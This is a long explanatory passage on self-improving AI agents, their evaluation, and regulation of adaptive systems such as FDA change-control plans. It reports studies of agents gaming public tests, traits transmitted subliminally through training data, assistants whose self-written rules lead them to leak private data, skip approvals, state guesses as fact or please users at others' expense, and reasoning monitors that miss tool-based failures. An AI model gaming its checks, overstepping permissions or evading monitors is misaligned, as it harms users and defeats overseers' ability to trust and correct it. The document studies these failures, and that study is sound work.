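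Selection also favours versions that exploit flaws in the test. If one edit in fifty disabled a detector, the chance that at least one of 80 independent edits did so would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. A version with a disabled detector would get an excellent score and have a good chance of becoming a parent. A provider that tries many versions of a shopping assistant and keeps the one with the best customer ratings runs the same risk, because that version may be the best at hiding high prices.

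### Fresh tests

The usual remedy is to score the winner again on tasks that were not used in the search. In the example, its expected score would fall from 66% to the true 50%. The new score would no longer be biased upwards, but it would still be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way with 60 tasks, or 7 with 200.

Hidden tasks stop being an independent test once the developer uses them to choose between versions, for example by running them after every iteration and keeping the changes that do well. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) is about this reuse of benchmarks. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about four out of 80 such changes would pass, and the chance that at least one would is 98%.

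One way to control this is to limit the total chance of a false pass across the whole run. To keep it below 5%, the developer could allow each of the 80 tests a chance of 0.0625%, though weak but real improvements would then often fail. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a more flexible system. It checks each change with a test that stays valid however long testing continues, counts the risk of error toward a fixed limit, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The system changes only a small adapter and the versioned code around the base model, which stays frozen. Certificates like these would give an outsider more to check than a single final score.

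A new test still measures only what its author chose to measure. An auditor acting for the bookkeeper would need tasks scored on what she paid and whether she needed the goods, and would have to keep those tasks secret from both the provider and the assistant.

### How often the scores mislead

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how often agents raise their scores on public tests without improving on a separate, hidden set of tasks that represents the real goal. The study tested three leading language models in five agent designs and analysed thousands of runs in which agents used the public tests to improve code step by step. The public score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of runs on code for graphics processors and 46.8% of runs on a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases increased from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

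The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but its definition doesn't require a deliberate trick. It also covers code that happens to suit only the public tests, as the lucky winner in the earlier example would. For someone who depends on the score, whether the trick was deliberate matters less than the trend, because the score becomes less informative as an agent keeps improving itself against the same tests. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced reward hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the processor tests. It had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems, and in some settings it made reward hacking worse.

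Improving on failed tasks can also damage what already worked. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition that rules this out on average. ("Harness" is their word for the prompts, code and tools around a fixed model.) Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails and L the gain from those tasks, averaged over all tasks. Let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the developer accepts on tasks the agent already does well. Then

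change in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant fails 20% of its tasks, and a rewrite gains 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.05, the rewrite could lose up to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 on the other tasks, so it improves the average by at least 0.02. If δ is 0.10, the loss could be 0.08, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. A tester can only estimate these quantities, so the rule for accepting a change adds a margin for error.

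The rule becomes too strict for an assistant that is already very good. If the assistant earns 97% of the possible reward and fails 3% of tasks, no rewrite can gain more than 0.03, but with δ at 0.05 the rule counts a possible loss of almost 0.05 against it. Cai and colleagues therefore add a version of the rule that measures a rewrite's actual losses on the old tasks.

The guarantee covers only the average reward over users' tasks. The reward for each task is at most 1, so a $5,000 payment to the wrong account may count no more than a clumsy email unless the designer scales the rewards to reflect the difference. A rewrite could therefore pass the rule even though the bookkeeper would reject it.

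The test itself can also change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are open to reward hacking because they keep the same measure of success throughout. Its own system lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only if it agrees with independent, known answers. This may make the test harder to exploit, but an auditor also has to track changes to the evaluator, since a score of 60% from one evaluator may not mean the same as 60% from the next.

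### Reading code and reading weights

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the prompts, memory, tools and code around a language model as usually faster and easier to reverse than updates to the model itself. Such changes are also easier to inspect than changes to the model's weights, which can't be read line by line. A reader can see that version 114 no longer writes markers, restore the missing lines, and run the test again.

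An auditor who reads the training data instead may still miss what a model learns from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never mentioned animals.

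Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers took number lists generated by a model that had become hostile to people after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and models trained on numbers from a harmless model did so less than 1% of the time.

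The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no message that any reader could decode. A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows how this can happen. Its answers about numbers depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Training gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising b to 1, which also changes its answers about numbers from 0 to 1. A copy of the original model then learns to imitate the teacher's numbers. Ordinary training raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, because both affect the answer. The copy now has a preference for owls too, though it was trained only on numbers. In a model built differently, the answers about numbers might depend on a and some third weight, so imitating the teacher would leave b at zero.

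Real models are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small training step when teacher and student share the same starting weights. They repeated the animal experiment with an openly available Qwen model, where the effect appeared for only some animals. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. Rewording the prompts was also usually enough to suppress the effect.

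Nobody has shown that a preference for a particular shop can spread this way in a commercial assistant. But providers train new models on text from older ones, often from the same family. If version 12 of the assistant favoured one shop and wrote arithmetic problems to train version 13, an auditor could read every problem and find nothing wrong. A record of which model wrote the data would help more, because the auditor could test both versions for the same preference. Training a model on its own output can also weaken its safety training, even if the model has no bias to pass on.

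### AI systems that help build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided these problems by leaving its language model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could also update the model by rewriting their own training programs. AI companies are already giving their models part of this work, though people still supervise it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

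The figure comes from Anthropic, which notes that it used its own models to rate the work, and those models may share Claude's blind spots. The share also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. If Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks and people lead 74 five-hour tasks, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours.

OpenAI has published a similar account of its own research, *Research acceleration*, which according to Willison (2026) includes details of how the company's research team uses coding agents. Outsiders can test the models that come out of this work, but those tests don't show how much of the work a model did, or what it changed. To check that, they would need an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's that records who or what proposed each change, which data and tests the developers used, and who approved the result. Attestation could then help confirm that the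 model in the archive is the one customers get.

Such checks are rare. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the least work has been done on measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. Checking Anthropic's percentage would be comparatively simple. Outside reviewers could estimate Claude's share to within about 6 percentage points by rating 200 randomly chosen pieces of the company's research. They would need access to the internal records, an agreed definition of "led", and a sample that the company hadn't picked.

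## Personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools

Some personal assistants now rewrite themselves on their users' computers and learn from whatever those users say, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its code in a laboratory and learned from a fixed set of programming tests. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source assistant that people use for jobs such as sorting an inbox or planning a trip. It learns by changing a set of text files that the user can open, while the weights of its language model stay the same. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, these text files and a few conventions define how the assistant behaves.

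### How a remark becomes a rule

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, two parts of the program's documentation, describe most of the files:

| File | What it holds | When the model reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, rules and priorities | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and relationships, written as commands | Every session |
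| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Every private session |
| Dated notes | Each day's observations | The last two days' notes at a fresh start, older ones when it searches |
| Learned skills | Procedures the assistant has written for itself | When a task calls for one |

Suppose the bookkeeper tells her assistant to always use the blue invoice template instead of asking which one she wants. The assistant may write this into USER.md or a dated note straight away. If the conversation gets long enough to need summarising, the program first runs a hidden turn that reminds the model to save anything important. A scheduled process called dreaming later moves some of the notes into MEMORY.md. After every ten model steps in a conversation, a background review can turn a method that worked into a learned skill, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*.

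Dreaming promotes a note only if it passes several tests, including how often the assistant has recalled it and how varied the searches that found it were. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, these counts are part of the feedback r. They measure how much the assistant has used a note, so a note about a favourite shop could score well regardless of the shop's prices. The user's approval also influences the files, as users' approval influenced the training of GPT-4o, but here one person's praise can change their own assistant the same day.

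### From an insurance form to a dinner message

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, show how a useful rule can cause trouble later. They built an assistant with files like OpenClaw's and gave it the records of a fictional user, Alice Chen. While learning from earlier tasks, a version running on the model Grok 4.3 added a rule to its AGENTS.md that it should "ALWAYS include the subscriber's complete member ID, group number, employer" and the providers' names in all benefits, insurance, reimbursement and form-preparation tasks. The text described the rule as a permanent standing instruction. The rule makes sense for a reimbursement form, which an insurer might send back without those numbers.

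Later, Alice asked the assistant to write Bob Smith a casual message saying that household admin might make her late for dinner. The assistant included her insurance numbers, bank balance, account and routing numbers, and latest rent payment. A copy of the assistant that had never learned anything got the same request and stayed within the test's limits.

But Alice had asked for the "full-context picture", including her member IDs and banking details, so the assistant was following her instruction. The test counts the message as a privacy failure because Bob needed none of this to know when she would arrive. It therefore judges the assistant by her interests. The rule also doesn't mention bank accounts, so it can't fully explain the message.

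### The first evidence of misevolution

A year earlier, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe through ordinary learning, without an attacker. The researchers call this misevolution. They found a loss of safety whether an agent changed its model, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the order of steps it follows).

Models trained on tasks they had created themselves gradually became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-use agent trained this way stopped avoiding phishing websites. An automatic search for a better coding workflow selected one that generates three answers and combines them. The refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

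In the tool experiments, agents first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a tool for it. They then got a similar task with a possible trap, such as an archive containing a malicious file path. An average of 65.5% of runs across eight models were unsafe. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code that the researchers had planted in popular GitHub projects. When asked to turn such a project into a tool, the highest refusal rate among six models was 7.28%.

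The memory experiments matter most for the bookkeeper because her assistant writes notes every day. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before those rounds, but only 54.4% afterward, when it had access to its notes. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes were about fixing software, and the model's weights had not changed.

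Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. The agents often chose what had earned good ratings over what the situation called for. A service agent pleased a customer at its company's expense by offering a refund nobody had asked for. A medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of the answers were unsafe, compared with none when the agents didn't have the memories.

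The researchers had invented those memories, so the cases show that agents follow a misleading pattern when they have one, not how often such patterns arise. In a more natural version, an agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten. Its performance was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single simulation with few questions, but a check at round 50 would have given no warning.

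*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the 40-case test on 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers, with or without memories. In the customer-service cases, adding memories raised the other ten models' rate of unsafe answers from at most 10% to at least 90%. In the sales cases, these ten already gave unsafe answers 40–80% of the time without memories, so memory was only part of the problem there.

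An assistant that passes all 40 cases could still have a failure rate of about 7%, and the result provides little evidence about other kinds of self-modification. When Liu and colleagues tested tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused a tool unsafely in 40% of cases.

Telling an agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, helped somewhat. In the earlier study, this cut the rate of unsafe answers in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. Liu and colleagues got mixed results with the newer models. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to zero in the sales cases but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

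### Pairing each assistant with a frozen copy

If an assistant fails after it has learned something, it might have failed anyway. Das and colleagues therefore paired each learning assistant with a frozen copy that started out identical and never changed. They tested three language models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Each sequence of tasks went like this:

1. The learning assistant works through five ordinary tasks, with up to three attempts at each. It gets feedback on whether it completed the task and can edit one part of itself: its instructions, its memory or its tools and skills.
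2. The researchers switch learning off.
3. The assistant and its frozen copy each get the same five new tasks in separate sessions. Both could complete them without doing anything unsafe.
4. Language models judge whether each answer completed the task, whether it was safe, and whether a failure can be traced to something the assistant had learned. The assistant never sees the safety judgments.

There were 48 sequences, one for each combination of three editable parts, four settings (such as household administration and professional work) and four types of failure. Each sequence included five safety tests and was run on three models, for a total of 720 tests. The environment was fairly realistic, with 2,220 linked records spread over 89 files, so the same doctor or colleague could appear in Alice's email, calendar and contacts.

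With learning, the assistants completed 340 of the 720 tests (47.2%), compared with 257 (35.7%) for the frozen copies. But they failed on safety in 316 tests (43.9%), while the frozen copies never did.

| What the assistant could edit | Safety failures in 240 tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 93 | 38.8% |
| Memory | 89 | 37.1% |
| Tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |

Kimi K2.5 failed most often, in 60.8% of its tests, and GPT 5.6 Luna least often, in 30.0%. The failures were split almost evenly among four types: revealing private information, applying a rule where it didn't belong, stating guesses as facts, and skipping a confirmation or permission. Letting Kimi K2.5 edit its tools also lowered its completion rate by 12.5 percentage points, because it wrote tools that suited only the tasks it had made them for.

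The frozen copies' perfect record may be partly due to their completing fewer tasks, which gave them fewer chances to reveal anything. Some tests also referred to habits that only the learning assistant had acquired, such as Alice's "usual complete coordination note", and a copy that didn't know the habit couldn't overdo it.

### Why 43.9% is not an everyday failure rate

Das and colleagues were looking for failures. For each sequence, they began with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the assistant passed without having learned anything. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, searching for a version that the learning assistant failed and the frozen copy passed. The learning assistant's 316 failures and the frozen copy's zero are therefore partly a result of how the tests were chosen. The researchers say that the runs they found don't represent all possible runs.

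The results for all the candidate tasks, including the discarded ones, are more informative. The learning assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the frozen copies in 833. Das and colleagues also report how often only one of the pair failed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Frozen copy failed | Frozen copy was safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Learning assistant failed** | 591 | 514 | 1,105 |
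| **Learning assistant was safe** | 242 | 2,088 | 2,330 |
| **Total** | 833 | 2,602 | 3,435 |

The failure rate was 32.2% with learning and 24.3% without, or about a third higher with learning. That gap is much smaller than 316 against zero, and it may still be larger than in ordinary use because the program was rewriting tasks to widen it. Statistical tests put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion, but this overstates the evidence because many of the candidates were rewritten versions of the same task and so weren't independent.

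Chance also affects the results on the selected tests. Only the frozen copy failed in 242 of the 3,435 attempts, or 7%. Suppose that two identical assistants each failed alone 7% of the time by chance, and that results on different versions of a test were independent. For about 35% of tests (1 − 0.93⁶), a search through six versions would then find at least one that only the first assistant failed.

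The main protection against such flukes is the language model that judges whether a failure came from something the assistant had learned. Das and colleagues compared their safety judge with human labels on 70 answers and found only two errors, but they report no such check for the model that judges causes. The study is good evidence that an assistant's own edits can lead to failures it would otherwise have avoided. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens to ordinary users.

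### Reading the changes

Many of the harmful edits in SEABench were in plain English, and an attentive user could have spotted them. One assistant added the line "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source" to its instructions. It later prepared a message that presented the internal approvals for a $185,000 contract as complete. Another added an instruction to present reconstructed information confidently and leave out any note that evidence was missing. It then reconstructed the outcome of a workshop from the attendees' roles.

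Notes that contain words like "all", "always" or "permanent" are worth checking carefully. OpenClaw's documentation suggests that any note affecting later actions should state when it applies, when it expires, what the assistant should avoid and who gave the instruction. Alice's insurance rule would have been much safer as "When filling in a form for the insurer, include the member number."

Tools are harder to check. An assistant running on GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a hiking trip planner that hid booking references only if whoever called it turned that option on. The fault is in one short line of code, and a user who can't program would probably miss it. When Alice later asked the assistant for a reply to her hiking club, it produced one version with the references hidden and another with all of them visible.

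An OpenClaw user also has to check more than one place for changes. The instructions and memory files are in a workspace that the user can track with Git, a program that records every saved version of a file. Learned skills are in a different folder with their own history, so someone who reads only the Git record will miss them. When a background review changes a skill, OpenClaw shows a short notice in its control panel but, by default, not in the messaging app where the user may be talking to the assistant.

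The assistant may also be keeping part of this record itself. An older OpenClaw template allows it to update MEMORY.md and save its own changes to the Git history without asking. The bookkeeper could get a record as independent as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive by having another program copy the files every night to a disk that her assistant can't reach.

### Requiring approval

As of November 2026, OpenClaw applies learned skills immediately unless the user changes a setting. In "propose" mode, a background review saves a draft of the skill and the reason for it, and the draft takes effect only if the user approves it. If the draft would change an existing skill, the user sees the old and new text side by side. The setting covers only skills that background reviews write. Dreaming, which updates MEMORY.md, has a separate switch and is also on by default.

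How well approval works depends on how well the user can foresee what a rule will do. If Alice had seen the insurance rule right after an afternoon of paperwork, she would probably have accepted it. She could have caught the problem by asking how the rule would affect a message to a friend, but few people will ask that about every draft. OpenClaw holds up to 50 drafts for approval, and a user who finds 50 waiting may approve them all.

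Requiring approval for actions can be easier than requiring it for edits. OpenClaw's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy", so the model might not follow a note telling it to ask before paying. OpenClaw's approval settings are meant for such limits. If the bookkeeper uses them to require her consent for every payment, the requirement doesn't depend on the assistant's notes, though she would still have to judge whether each payment is a good one.

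The program's developers can change these protections too. Older editions of OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* and *Dreaming* describe both features as off by default. An older edition of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* says the assistant asked the user before putting a proposed skill into use. By October 2026, automatic learning was on by default. According to an unofficial guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, the automatic edits in release 2026.10.4 didn't save the earlier version of a skill.

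A test release on October 15 saved earlier versions but removed propose mode. For users who had chosen that mode, the upgrade tool made the cautious choice and switched background learning off, but it didn't tell them. By November, propose mode was back in the documentation. A user who had carefully set up her assistant in early October would have needed to check her settings twice within a few weeks.

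### Restoring an earlier version

OpenClaw now saves a copy of a learned skill before every change, and the user can restore it by pressing a button or typing "undo". It keeps the latest ten versions of each skill. If the assistant revised its purchasing skill every working day, the oldest copy would be two weeks old. If the skill began to favour one shop early in the month and a bookkeeper noticed only at the end, she could not restore the earlier version unless she had her own backup.

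Undoing an edit doesn't undo what the assistant did because of it. Alice's bank details would still be on Bob's phone. The assistant may also have written other notes while the rule was in force, for example that Alice likes thorough messages, and those notes could lead it to learn a similar rule again. To be safe, she would have to restore all the files to the same date and lose the useful things the assistant had learned since.

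### Running a frozen copy at home

OpenClaw's files also let a user keep a frozen copy of an assistant. The program can run several agents with separate workspaces, so the bookkeeper could save her assistant's files today, start a second agent from them next month with learning switched off, and give the copy and her current assistant the same requests. Both would have to use the same language model, or she would also be measuring the effect of changing models. She would also have to stop the copy from sending messages or placing orders.

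She is unlikely to be able to measure a failure rate this way. If the true difference were as large as in the SEABench candidate tasks, she would need to compare about 260 pairs of answers for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A few well-chosen requests could still be useful, because she can read the answers that differ and look for the reason. A message to a friend, a purchase from a new shop and a request with missing information would each test for a type of failure that Das and colleagues found.

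If the two agents answer differently, she can narrow down the cause. Das and colleagues note that their comparison can only attribute a difference to the whole learning process, and that attributing it to a particular edit would require two assistants that differ only in that edit. In Alice's case, someone could ask for the dinner message several times with the insurance rule in the current files and several times with it deleted. If the bank details appeared just as often without the rule, they would have to look for another cause.

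### Reading the assistant's reasoning

Users can sometimes also read the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Das and colleagues used GPT 5.6 Sol to label 480 traces from Kimi K2.5, half from learning assistants and half from frozen copies, without showing it the test results. Plans to include risky information appeared in 52.5% of the learning assistants' traces and 27.9% of the frozen copies' traces. Decisions to go beyond a safety limit appeared in 39.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

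The researchers then built a monitor that checks a trace before the answer is sent. A statistical program trained on some of the labelled traces picks out suspicious ones, and GPT 5.6 Sol checks whether the risk is still present in the final plan. On 192 traces set aside for testing, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe traces (9.7%).

Harmful outputs made up 41% of that test, but they should be much rarer in normal use. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant produces 20 answers a day and one in a hundred is harmful. At the same error rates, the monitor would raise about two false alarms a day and catch a harmful answer about once a week. She might accept false alarms on payments and messages to strangers, but she would probably start ignoring the alarms if the monitor checked everything.

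The monitor stopped 90.0% of harmful outputs after the assistant changed its instructions and 88.9% after it changed its memory, but only 54.8% after it changed its tools. Tool changes also caused the most failures in the main results. If the fault is in a tool's code, the trace may show only a plan to use the hiking tool, which looks harmless.

Many users can't see the full trace. The company behind Grok 4.3 encrypts its raw reasoning, and its summaries mostly repeated the request, so Das and colleagues left the model out of this analysis. GPT 5.6 Luna provides short summaries, some of them empty. In those summaries, the share of risks that stayed unresolved was slightly lower for the learning assistants (27.6%) than for the frozen copies (29.6%), although the learning assistants had failed far more of the selected tests. Some warning signs became a little more common, but someone reading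 the summaries could easily have concluded that learning had made the assistant no less safe. In 2026, OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable.

A provider can see the traces it hides from users, so it could run such a monitor on their behalf. The bookkeeper would then have to trust the provider to look for failures that cost her money as well as failures that embarrass the provider. Das and colleagues also recommend inspecting outputs, because a trace may not show what a faulty tool will do. She can inspect a message to a friend herself by reading the draft before it is sent.

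## Approving changes in advance for adaptive medical devices

Medical regulators have tried approving changes before they are made, whereas OpenClaw users who choose propose mode have to judge each new skill as it arrives. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale, including software that uses AI to read scans or to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before changing such a device significantly. Under a December 2022 law, it can skip the new application if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers the change.

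### What a plan contains

The agency's current advice, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts that the FDA's December 2024 edition explains at length:

- The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends a small number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every device will get the same version.
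- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the scores that a new version must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

If a change is on the list, a manufacturer that follows the protocol can release the new version without asking the FDA again. If the new version fails its test because of a flaw in the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized.

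The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original matters because small losses add up. If each version could be two percentage points less accurate than the last, five updates could take a device from 96% accuracy to 86% while passing every comparison with the previous version. The law also requires a manufacturer seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to another manufacturer's device with a plan to use the version that existed before any changes under the plan for the comparison.

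### An invented update

Suppose that hospital software flags chest X-rays showing a misplaced feeding tube, so that a radiologist looks at them first. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on new X-rays. The test set contains 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes, which the developers can't use for training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of these that the software catches must be at least 90%. If it catches a share p, the interval is approximately

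p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 400)

A version that catches 376 of the 400 has a p of 94% and an interval from 91.7% to 96.3%, so it passes. A version that catches 368 has a p of 92% and an interval from 89.3% to 94.7%. It fails even though 92% is above the floor, because its interval includes true rates below 90%.

If the test had used 1,000 X-rays and the result had still been 92%, the lower limit would have been 90.3% and the version would have passed. But the manufacturer has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because if it could keep adding X-rays until the software passed, a bad version would have many chances to pass by luck.

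A good score isn't always enough. The last two rows of this table adapt examples from the FDA's guidance:

| What the manufacturer did | Test result | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained the software as planned | 376 of 400 | It can release the update |
| Retrained the software as planned | 368 of 400 | It can't release the update |
| Retrained it, but changed how experts decide which tubes are misplaced | 376 of 400 | It needs a new submission, because it didn't follow the protocol |
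| Taught it to detect collapsed lungs as well | Any score | It needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't include this |

The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, since software that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

### What doctors and patients can read

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised the device (file number DEN220040) together with a plan for later changes, and its diagnostic model has since been updated under that plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for catching the disease and avoiding false positives. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The protocol also required a check that the new version was not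 meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

A doctor can use this to learn what standard the update had to meet. But the FDA didn't have to see the test results before release, so the doctor relies on the manufacturer to have run the test properly.

The FDA publishes a summary of its reasons for authorising a device. It recommends that this summary cover the planned changes, the tests, the required scores and how users will hear about updates. The summary is most useful for learning what the manufacturer may change. For changes already made, a doctor can check the device's labelling, which includes its instructions. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe each of these changes, the data supporting it and the device's current performance. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

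Public summaries can omit basic information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 45.8% of the summaries reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the people whose data the manufacturer had used, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. A patient from a group that the summary doesn't mention can't tell from it whether the device works as well for them as for others.

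Patients may also want to know whether an update would have changed their own diagnosis. The 2024 guidance suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning old patient data on the new version, and telling patients if the results differ in a way that matters medically. The FDA doesn't require them to do either.

Plans for changes approved in advance are still uncommon. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those were in radiology. A manufacturer with a plan may never use it.

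### Devices that keep learning

Fibresolve is a locked device, which means its model stays the same between releases. A device could instead keep learning from patients and install its own changes. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that such a device could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but treats them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what the software may change. It also distinguishes updates that go to every device from local ones, which adapt a device to a particular hospital or patient. With local updates, two hospitals with the same product could get different results for the same scan.

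Frequent updates also need a lot of test data. If 2% of X-rays showed a misplaced tube, the manufacturer in the example would need about 20,000 X-rays to find 400 new cases. It could hardly collect that many every week, so it would have to reuse old cases, and the test would gradually become less independent, as with the coding agents' benchmarks. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

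### Could a plan cover the user's interests?

Checking feeding tube placement suits this approach because the tube is either in the right place or not, and radiologists can usually agree on which. The software also performs only this task, so the manufacturer can collect test cases that closely resemble real ones.

The FDA is considering other methods for medical devices built on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper about them, which sets no policy and is open for comments until October 19. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such a device may accept open-ended requests, and may change when someone alters its prompts, the way it retrieves information or its underlying model. This makes it hard to confine the device to one intended use. The FDA is considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools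 test doctors, and accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring may have to include the general-purpose model on which the device is built.

The bookkeeper's assistant has the same problems, but a plan could still cover parts of its work. The provider could promise, for example, that the assistant will find an offer within 2% of the lowest price in at least 90% of test purchases. An independent tester could check this by looking up the prices and using the same statistics as for the feeding tubes.

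The provider could also promise that commissions won't influence the assistant's choices, and run the paired test before every update. In the toner example, the choice changed in 40% of pairs. If that much variation is normal, a tester would need about 615 pairs to measure the effect of a commission to within 5 percentage points, and about 15,400 to measure it to within 1 point, but a provider could simulate that many orders.

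An average could hide a bias that appears only when a sponsor sells the product. The plan would therefore need a separate minimum standard for purchases that can earn the provider a commission, much as the FDA recommends separate tests for high-risk groups of patients.

A test for whether an order was in her interest is much harder to write. Where no definitive medical test exists, a panel of clinicians can decide the right answer. A panel of experienced buyers might agree on which toner was cheapest, but not on whether next-day delivery was worth $4 to her or whether she needed toner at all. She could judge the order herself after seeing every alternative, but that would measure her informed preference rather than her interest. The experiments on flattery showed that people can prefer an assistant that serves them badly.

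In the FDA's terms, her assistant's notes are local changes, so a test of the provider's standard version wouldn't cover them. A plan could let the assistant save delivery addresses freely, but require a test or her approval before it changed which shops it tries first.

A plan could therefore hold a provider to specific promises about prices, commissions and privacy. These promises overlap with the duty of loyalty, but a regulator couldn't approve "acts in the user's interest" in the same way, because there is no agreed right answer to test it against.

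### What triggers a new check

Rules for other AI systems differ in what makes a new check necessary:

| Rule | What triggers a new check | Who does the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a failure to follow it | The FDA |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification that the provider didn't plan in advance | The provider or an outside assessor |
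| Illinois SB 315, audit | The passing of a year | An independent auditor |
| Illinois SB 315, report | A new or substantially modified model | The developer |

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The assessment checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Under Recital 128, substantial modifications include a change of purpose and any change that may affect whether the system complies, such as new software architecture. Systems that keep learning after release have an exemption similar to the FDA's. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the first assessment.

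How well the exemption works will depend on how precisely providers have to describe the changes. The description "The system learns which suppliers the user prefers" could cover both an assistant that finds the bookkeeper better prices and one that gradually sends her to a sponsor. Article 43(4) doesn't set a required level of detail, whereas the FDA recommends describing specific changes and a test for each.

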